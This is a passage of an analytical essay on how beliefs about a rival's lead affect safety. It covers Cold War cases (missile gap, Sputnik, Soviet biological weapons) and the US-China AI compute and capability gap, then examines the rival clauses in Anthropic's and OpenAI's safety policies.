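The United States responded by building more missiles. Before 1957, President Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. In his first months in office, President Kennedy tripled the rate at which the country built missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce the Minuteman, a new ICBM. His administration kept to these plans after the missile gap had turned out to be a myth, and eventually settled on a thousand Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, called this a "hedge" in case the Soviet Union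 expanded its force later.

The Soviet Union expanded its ICBM force. A *National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1963 put the number of operational Soviet ICBM launchers at 105 to 120, at or near sites where construction had begun before December 1961. The American build-up was therefore not an absurd hedge against Soviet expansion, although it may have encouraged that expansion.

A government can build a large missile force carefully, so buying more missiles does not necessarily mean cutting safety. But the speed of the build-up created a shared danger, even if every missile was well made. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the sprint hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, and better intelligence could have delayed it.

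There is less evidence about precautions. Stafford and colleagues describe three choices that trade safety for military advantage: keeping nuclear forces on high alert, leaving out locks that stop a warhead from detonating without a secret code, and letting commanders fire without asking the president. Eisenhower let some commanders in Europe do this last thing, knowing that it raised the risk of an unintended war. But he did so because he feared a Soviet invasion, so the decision can't be blamed on the missile gap.

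The alert levels of American bombers are more relevant. The Air Force feared that Soviet missiles would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept part of the fleet ready to take off within 15 minutes and, by 1961, kept some bombers in the air with live weapons. This sacrificed safety, partly because of the fear of a Soviet missile lead. The flights continued for years after the missile gap was disproved and ended only in 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. But the Soviet Union had a large missile force by then, so the continued flights don't show that the Air Force ignored the correction.

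The worst accident of the period happened on the side that was behind. In October 1960 a new Soviet ICBM exploded at its launch site, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces and killing or injuring hundreds of other people. The CIA study in Bird and Bird's collection attributes the disaster to a malfunction, but histories of the Soviet programme usually also blame haste, because technicians were working on a fully fuelled missile. The Soviet leaders knew how few missiles they had, so this looks like a country taking risks to catch up. However, the victims were all Soviet, and a danger to its own people gives a government some reason to be careful even in a race.

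Not all US leaders became more cautious when they learned that their country was ahead. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise nuclear attack. Some apparently believed that the United States would have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. Kennedy did not adopt the plans, and this interpretation rests on the record of one meeting.

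### Sputnik

The Americans made the opposite mistake before the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. They knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and Eisenhower did not make speed a priority for their own. The error became public on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit. The United States then hurried its delayed Vanguard project. A launch in December failed, but the country put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

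This fits the expectation that news of a close rival makes a competitor speed up. It shows little about safety, because a failed satellite launch threatens hardly anyone beyond the launch site. Most of the reaction was spending. Bird and Bird list new science courses, financial aid for students and funding for about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. In the mid-1960s, NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

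Sputnik also helped create the American belief in a missile gap. The Soviet Union really was ahead in launching a satellite, but Americans wrongly took this as a sign that it was also ahead in producing missiles. The rocket that launched Sputnik was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and in about 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better model.

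### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. At least partly because of this false belief, the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

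There is direct evidence of poor safety in this case. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, reportedly after workers failed to replace an air filter. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982.) Stafford and colleagues mention several other escapes from Soviet laboratories. A laboratory leak resembles the disasters in the models more closely than a bomber crash does, because a germ that spreads from person to person could reach every country, although anthrax rarely spreads that way.

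It is less clear that beliefs about the United States caused the carelessness. *Are you really in a race?* says that the Soviet Union thought it was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, say that Soviet biologists favoured performance over safety because the Americans might catch up, which implies that the biologists thought they were ahead. Either belief might lead to haste, but the first account would suggest that laggards cut corners, and the second that leaders do. Secrecy may also have contributed, because a government breaking a treaty can't admit to a leak or let outsiders inspect its laboratories. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat.

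The false belief also lasted a long time. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, wrote that he abandoned it only after visiting American sites in December 1991, two decades after the American programme had closed. Nixon's public announcement had not dispelled the belief, because a closed programme looks much the same from outside as one that continues in secret.

### Four cases in a table

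Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, sorted by whether information about capabilities was private or public and whether the gap between the laggard and a capable leader was small or large. For each combination, they give the level of risk they think the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low (South African nuclear programme) | High (ICBM race) |
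| Public information | High (space race) | Low (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

The pattern follows from their model, in which weak states are the reckless ones when capabilities are private, and evenly matched states are the reckless ones when capabilities are public.

The ICBM case fits the model badly because the United States, which is supposed to be the laggard, was ahead. It misjudged the Soviet Union and thought it was behind, but the model does not allow for false beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American build-up might not have happened if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims, but the leaders could not have done so because the claims were false. The "high" risk also refers to the growth of the missile force, which is a poor measure of precautions.

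The space race sped up once the gap was small and publicly known. But Emery-Xu and colleagues concede in a note that it was probably less risky than many other technology races. The accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended.

South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear device in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first one thermonuclear, but all six were simpler fission devices. The superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads by then, so it is unclear why this counts as a small gap. The evidence for low risk is that secrecy kept South Africa's rivals from starting their own programmes and limited the international response. The account does not cover how safely South Africa built or stored the devices.

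The fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil did not race because everybody could see how far behind they were. But both countries stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s and had worked on sensitive nuclear technology in secret. Countries that did join received help with peaceful nuclear technology and faced retaliation if they cheated, so being far behind is only one of several possible reasons for their restraint.

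Emery-Xu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, and they can't be more than that because none of the four includes a measure of how much safety a state gave up. The table also leaves out the atomic bomb and the Soviet biological weapons programme, where the evidence about safety is better.

### From missiles to compute

Belfield chose his main cases as warnings, because the fear of a race turned out to be mistaken. He also mentions underestimates, such as American officials' belief that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb, when it needed four. Overestimates may be more common, since rivals boast and armed services want money. In the mid-1950s the United States expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of long-range bombers, but it built only 93. A few hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate how often governments misjudge a lead, or how often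 a misjudgement reduces safety.

The cases are better evidence that such mistakes can last for years and may be corrected too late to matter. The atomic bomb project and the missile build-up both continued after their original reason had gone. By then each had money, staff and a new justification. If AI programmes behave the same way, estimates of a rival's compute will have the most influence before a government commits to a sprint, when they are also likely to be least accurate.

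Large data centres are easier to detect than missiles because they use enormous amounts of electricity and are difficult to hide from satellites, but it is harder to tell what they are being used for. A photograph of a missile on its launcher shows its purpose fairly well, while a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model, serving customers or standing idle. A rival can also rent chips in another country. An analyst could therefore count every data centre correctly and still misjudge the rival's lead.

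An AI developer, like a laboratory that grows anthrax, could cause a disaster while it is still working on the technology, whereas a missile does most of its harm if somebody fires it. Haste during development therefore matters more for AI than for missiles, which makes the Soviet biological weapons programme a closer parallel than the missile gap. A developer that discovers it is further ahead than it thought can also move chips from training to safety research within days, while the United States could not turn its surplus missiles into better safety tests.

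## How large the compute gap is and how much lead it gives

In late 2026, estimates put American compute at 3.5 to 16 times China's and the American capability lead at about three to nine months. The compute estimates differ mainly because analysts count different things, and the capability estimates differ because tests give different results. Nobody knows exactly how a lead in compute turns into a lead in capability.

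### What the ratios count

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the ratio between the countries at about 10 to 1.

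A newer IFP estimate puts the American compute lead at 16 to 1, but sources differ on what the ratio compares. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, describes it most specifically, as the ratio between the top American laboratories and the Chinese ones, including compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* uses the same number to compare the two countries, and Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, uses it to compare training compute.

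IFP must have changed what it counts or how it counts it, because growth in compute can't explain the rise from 10 to 16. Heffernan cites the higher figure in late October, less than three months after the IFP report came out. Even if American compute were quadrupling every year and Chinese compute had stood still, the ratio would have risen from 10 to only about 13.5 in that time.

The difference between 3.5 and 16 is harder to explain, since both figures supposedly compare laboratories. Parrack compares one company with another, while IFP may be comparing whole groups. Both figures could be right if the United States had four or five large laboratories for every Chinese one of the size Parrack has in mind. Another possible explanation is that Parrack's Chinese company is a giant such as ByteDance and IFP's group includes small start-ups.

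If the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, China has at most a tenth of the world's total. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, so if Beijing pooled every chip in the country, it would have about as much compute as one American company. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that export controls constrain a whole ecosystem more easily than a single training run. A country with few chips can still concentrate them on one good model, but it will have fewer left for running experiments and serving users.

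### Where China's chips come from

The gap in production is much wider than the gap in use. IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours puts the figure at about 50. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

If the production ratio is 50 to 1 and the ratio in use is 10 to 1, China makes only about a fifth of the computing power it uses. The rest arrives in four ways:

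- Chinese companies buy some chips legally. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect its own chip industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms then bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.
- Smugglers bring in others. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. That is less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives as nearly $10 billion, but nobody knows how many networks have gone undetected.
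- Foundries in allied countries may produce chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers.
- Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours calls this the largest channel.

In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. According to the White House, the best Chinese model of summer 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was also built using Nvidia chips in Thailand.

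### Turning a ratio into months

The usual conversion asks how long ago the leader had as much compute as the laggard has now. If the leader has R times as much compute, and its compute grows by a factor of G every year, the lead in months is

12 × log R / log G.

For example, if R = 16 and G = 4, the lead is 24 months, because going from 1 to 16 takes two quadruplings of 12 months each.

IFP arrives at only 13 months for the same ratio. For the formula to give 13 months, G must be 16^(12/13), or about 13. Chips alone don't account for this growth. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though compute itself grows somewhat faster because chip prices are falling. The rest has to come from better methods, which get more capability out of the same chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor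 of 3.2, the product is about 13.

This fits what is known of IFP's method. According to ChinaTalk, IFP works from how capabilities have historically scaled with compute, and Heffernan says it analysed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 13 months of progress, or 16 times the compute, corresponds to about 15 points. Each doubling of compute then corresponds to nearly 4 points, or 3.25 months. On this reading, the factor of 13 is how much more compute a developer would need to match a year of frontier progress without improving its methods.

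Two other published figures agree with this rate of 3.25 months per doubling. 80,000 Hours likens the benefit of distillation, which IFP puts at half the gap, to having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, close to the seven months that IFP expects from countering distillation. In its August report, IFP also claims that tighter export controls could raise the compute ratio to well over 100 to 1, and that all its proposals together might extend the capability lead to more than two years. Going from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1 would add almost 11 months. Adding the present lead of about eight months and the seven from countering distillation gives nearly 26 months.

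The August report's starting figures fit less well. A compute ratio of 10 to 1 should give a lead of 11 months without distillation, but the report's figures add up to 15. The seven months for distillation are an estimate by American industry, which has an interest in stopping the practice.

The formula with G = 13 also assumes that the laggard always has the leader's latest methods. Suppose instead that its methods trail the leader's by the full length of the lead. It then matches the leader's past capability only if it matches the leader's past compute, so only the fourfold annual growth in compute counts, and the lead at 16 to 1 becomes 24 months. The next table applies both assumptions to the published ratios.

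| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead if the laggard has the latest methods | Lead if its methods are as old as the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | One laboratory with another (Parrack) | 6 months | 11 months |
| 9 to 1 | The two countries (Parrack) | 10 months | 19 months |
| 10 to 1 | The two countries (IFP, August) | 11 months | 20 months |
| 16 to 1 | The top laboratories (IFP, later) | 13 months | 24 months |
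| 50 to 1 | Production of computing power (80,000 Hours) | 18 months | 34 months |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, and nearer the first, because researchers change employers, talk to each other and read papers. Epoch AI mentions that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. If every method took seven months to reach the laggard, a 16 to 1 compute gap would give a lead of about 16 months.

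Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which implies that each year of lead corresponds to a 3- to 10-fold advantage. So people who agree on the number of chips can still disagree by a year about the lead.

### Turning a ratio into research speed

Parrack instead uses compute to estimate research speed. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments depend on the results of others, and 3.5 times the compute gives only about 1.9 times the research speed at equal capability. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. At that rate, twice the compute would make a laboratory about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take four times the compute.

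With IFP's conversion, a constant compute ratio gives a constant lead, whereas with Parrack's the lead keeps growing. Suppose two laboratories start level and one works 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the slower one is where the faster one was 5.7 months earlier, and the gap grows by another 5.7 months every year. At a ratio of 3.5 to 1, the first table column and the square-root rule both give a lead of about six months after one year, but after three years they give 6 and 17 months respectively.

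Measured gaps have not widened like this. Chinese laboratories may learn enough from American ones to make up for their slower research, or compute may not yet speed up research as much as Parrack estimates. Parrack expects the effect to grow as AI systems do more of the research, so past gaps may be a poor guide to future ones.

The past relationship between compute and AI progress could also break down completely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) links growth in compute to growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, assuming that compute rather than research labour limits progress. The paper warns that its model would stop being accurate after a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. A laggard with a strong enough model might then gain a lot from the chips it already had.

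### How much distillation recovers

Chinese models trail by only about half the 13 months that a 16-to-1 compute advantage would imply. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it estimates recovers about 6.5 months.

Distillation is most useful for copying the skills that take American companies the most compute to develop. Their newest models learn many of these through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. According to the Hindustan Times article, American firms use more than half their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip most of the failed attempts by training on the finished answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per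 cent.

IFP calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments, which ChinaTalk calls useful but scarce evidence. The experiments differ considerably from the case that matters, in which a Chinese laboratory near the frontier distills models such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. DeepSeek could see everything its own model produced, including its reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. DeepSeek's small model also started with a low score, so it had more room to improve than a model near the frontier would. IFP notes that a student much smaller than its teacher benefits less.

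Subtracting the measured gap, which 80,000 Hours gives as 6.5 months, from the predicted 13 months also leaves 6.5 months. This supports the 6.5-month estimate only if the 13-month prediction is right. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1, the same conversion predicts a gap of about six months without any distillation. If unreleased American models make the true gap two months longer than the measured one, as ChinaTalk assumes, distillation would account for only 4.5 of the 13 months.

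Other estimates are similar or slightly lower. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months in total, because distillation is only one of their advantages. They can also wait for the expensive specialised training data that American laboratories bought to become much cheaper, and they can hear about new techniques or steal them.

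Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It describes most distillation as fairly harmless data processing and says the campaigns Anthropic has exposed likely had very mixed effects. Anthropic later reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. But a message count doesn't show how much a model learned, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

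Anthropic says that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the safeguards hold and IFP is right, the gap should grow towards 13 months as Chinese laboratories run out of new data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the gap could reach nine months. The US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap would not show which measure caused it.

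ByteDance might be a better comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly forbidden its researchers to distil any outside models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argues that a company copying Claude can at best keep closing the gap but will hardly ever overtake it. If ByteDance's models keep up with those of companies that do distil, the estimate of 6.5 months is probably too high. The comparison would still be imperfect, because ByteDance is much richer than the start-ups.

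### What the tests show

A gap in months is usually the time since the leading models first performed as well as the laggard's do now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. A government planning a slowdown would want the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast and depends on future compute, talent and access to American models.

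Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap with its capabilities index, while the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* report on these tests. The two governments also assessed Kimi K3 together, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

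| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the American frontier | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models with closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed ones | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months, and widening |
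| American and British governments | Kimi K3's cyber capabilities with those of American models | About 6 months |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two groups are not the same, so Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag for open-weight models does not show that the Chinese lag has shrunk from seven months.

The four-month figure also depends on how the gap is calculated. Epoch AI reports an average score gap of 8 points over the same period, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. After a big American release, a Chinese model may be far behind in score even though American models passed its level only recently.

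The gap between two models is quite uncertain even when both are scored on the same index. In December 2025, Epoch AI's table gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, a difference of about 6.4 months of progress at the usual rate. If the errors are independent, Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores imply a gap of about 3 to 12 months.

The gap looks narrowest in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, as reported by The Next Web (2026). This compares scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464.

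Expressing this difference as a percentage is misleading because in Arena's ratings, as in chess, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent without any change in the models. With a 39-point gap, voters should prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), which means voters should have preferred the American model about 85 per cent of the time or more.

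The Arena gap has therefore narrowed a great deal, but Arena measures what voters like. Two models can be equally pleasant for everyday questions while one is much better at long programming tasks or at finding security flaws. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

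Organisations that test the same models can still disagree about how the gap between Chinese and American models is changing. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, while CAISI said the gap was widening. The independent Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in its claim, and The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. These possible biases don't show who is right, but independent tests deserve more weight than either side's claims.

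### What a rival can see

The United States can learn a lot about Chinese hardware from the outside. IFP lists satellite images, infrared sensing, chip supply-chain records, intercepted communications and human sources, and recommends that American intelligence agencies prioritize them. This suggests that IFP does not think the agencies' information is already complete.

Electricity generation is easy to observe but can give a false impression of who is ahead. By IFP's figures, China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year and is adding capacity faster, but TIME points out that chips, not energy, currently hold Chinese AI back. Observers could conclude that China is ahead if they looked at power stations, or hopelessly behind if they looked at chip production.

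An exact count of a rival's chips would not show how much compute it uses for research and development, because companies also use chips to serve existing models. Suppose the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If American companies devoted 60 per cent of theirs to research and development and Chinese companies 30 per cent, the American lead in research compute would be 18 to 1. If the shares were reversed, it would be 4.5 to 1. IFP says that the leading companies now use more compute to develop new models than to serve existing ones, but neither government can easily check the other side's share.

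Americans can also download most of the best Chinese models and test them as much as they like, while Chinese researchers have to query American models through an interface that hides part of the reasoning, and can't query unreleased models at all. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead that public releases suggest. This is one writer's estimate, and a secret Chinese model would make the addition smaller.

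### How one model supports two beliefs

The reception of Kimi K3 shows that people can reach opposite conclusions from undisputed facts. Moonshot AI released the model in July 2026 and said it was comparable to the best American models. It reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. Someone who looked only at these results could reasonably have believed the American lead was almost gone.

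Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September K3 was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House said that Moonshot had trained it on banned American chips and data taken illicitly from American laboratories, a claim the Chinese embassy called unfounded. If the White House is right, K3 is evidence of how much China still depends on the United States. It is also evidence that restrictions have not stopped a Chinese company from getting close to the frontier.

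Commentators in Washington were already divided over the size of the U.S. lead. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported both Stanford's assessment that the lead had nearly vanished and an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Others replied that good test results did not mean China had solved its shortage of compute. All three positions are compatible, because a rival can be level on one popular test, seven months behind on a broader one, and have a tenth of the chips.

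Better measurement of the US lead may not change many minds. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Americans keep describing China as catching up even though evaluations have consistently put its models months behind American ones. She argues that they mistake China's plans for results, and resources such as electricity for frontier capability. She also met nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough.

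Chinese AI leaders often sound less confident than the Americans who worry about them. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes them as realistic about chip shortages and doubtful that they will overtake the United States soon. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate rather than imitate. Public statements are weak evidence of private beliefs, because American companies may exaggerate the threat to win support and Chinese ones may play down their progress to avoid new restrictions. But if these statements are sincere, the leader thinks the gap is small and the laggard thinks it is large. In the worked example based on Roussel and colleagues' game of pausing and racing, the outcome was safer when the leader thought the gap was large and the laggard thought it was small.

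## What AI companies have done when rivals were close

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival could lead them to change their safety rules. These voluntary documents, which the companies can rewrite, are the most direct evidence of how a developer expects to react to a lead. In 2026 OpenAI also paused training several times and shelved a model it was about to release, so some of its actions can be compared with its promises.

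### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, needed the next level of protection. In the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

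The May 2025 version was more specific. Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. It would first look for interim measures that gave the same protection, and it expected to rarely need a step as drastic as withdrawing a model.

Even this pledge had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would then be adding little to the total danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. A rival's lead alone would not have been enough, because the exception also required that the rival lack equivalent safeguards.

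Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then lists three situations in which rivals matter:

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
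| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

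The table has no row for a rival that is close behind and careless, so Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply where the model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution. After readers raised questions, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. This statement of intent is much weaker than the old promise.

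Most of the appendix applies only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Until a model meets one of these tests, the appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay, however far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is.

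Anthropic's duty to wait depends on whether the company believes it has a "significant lead", which it doesn't define in months or as a ratio of compute. This makes the clause the clearest written link between a perceived lead and caution. The clause doesn't mention compute, but a rival's chips are some of the best evidence of whether it will soon have a comparable model. Overestimating how many chips a rival has could release Anthropic from its duty to wait, even if its real lead were large. Uncertainty could also release it, because the duty begins only with clear evidence that nobody else is close. In the worked examples based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that underestimated its lead caused harm whatever the laggard did.

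The clause also covers American competitors, so a lead over Chinese companies would not be enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in November that its newest model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. With a rival that close, Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was ahead of every competitor.

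### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic loosened its commitment mainly because of what it expected rivals to do. It argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that accompanied version 3.0. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for other companies or governments to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. A company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".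 The ASL-3 safeguards had come at a reasonable cost, though, so Anthropic was worried mainly about future costs.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Passing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had passed one, and the tests were ambiguous enough to leave room for this. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automated AI research, but it admitted that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like. There is no sign that Anthropic reached this conclusion in bad faith. Still, when admitting to danger triggers such burdens, a pledge meant to make a company more cautious may instead make it less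 likely to admit to danger.

With so many possible reasons, nobody outside the company can tell how much the fear of falling behind contributed. The new policy may make such questions easier to answer, because Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because other companies' systems pose similar dangers, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external oversight body, must also approve the report. Researchers could then read what the company believed about its rivals at the time, unless Anthropic redacted that part.

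### The rival clause in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability. A system at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a system at the Critical level also needs them during development. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The framework itself sets conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system, and can then lower its safeguards in that area only if:

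- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

A rival could trigger the clause by releasing a dangerous model without protection, even if it were a start-up several months behind OpenAI. A lead in compute, even a tenfold one, would not trigger it. Similarly, the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment reacted more clearly to a rival's last unsafe move than to its position in the race.

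Under the third condition, two companies that both followed OpenAI's rule could not keep driving each other's safeguards lower, since neither could go below the other. A rival with no such rule could still lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above the rival's. The exception in Anthropic's 2025 policy didn't have even this limit.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary procedure. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have passed the same thresholds. OpenAI only has to announce formal adjustments under the rival clause, so a rival's release could lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without the public hearing of it. There is no evidence that this has happened.

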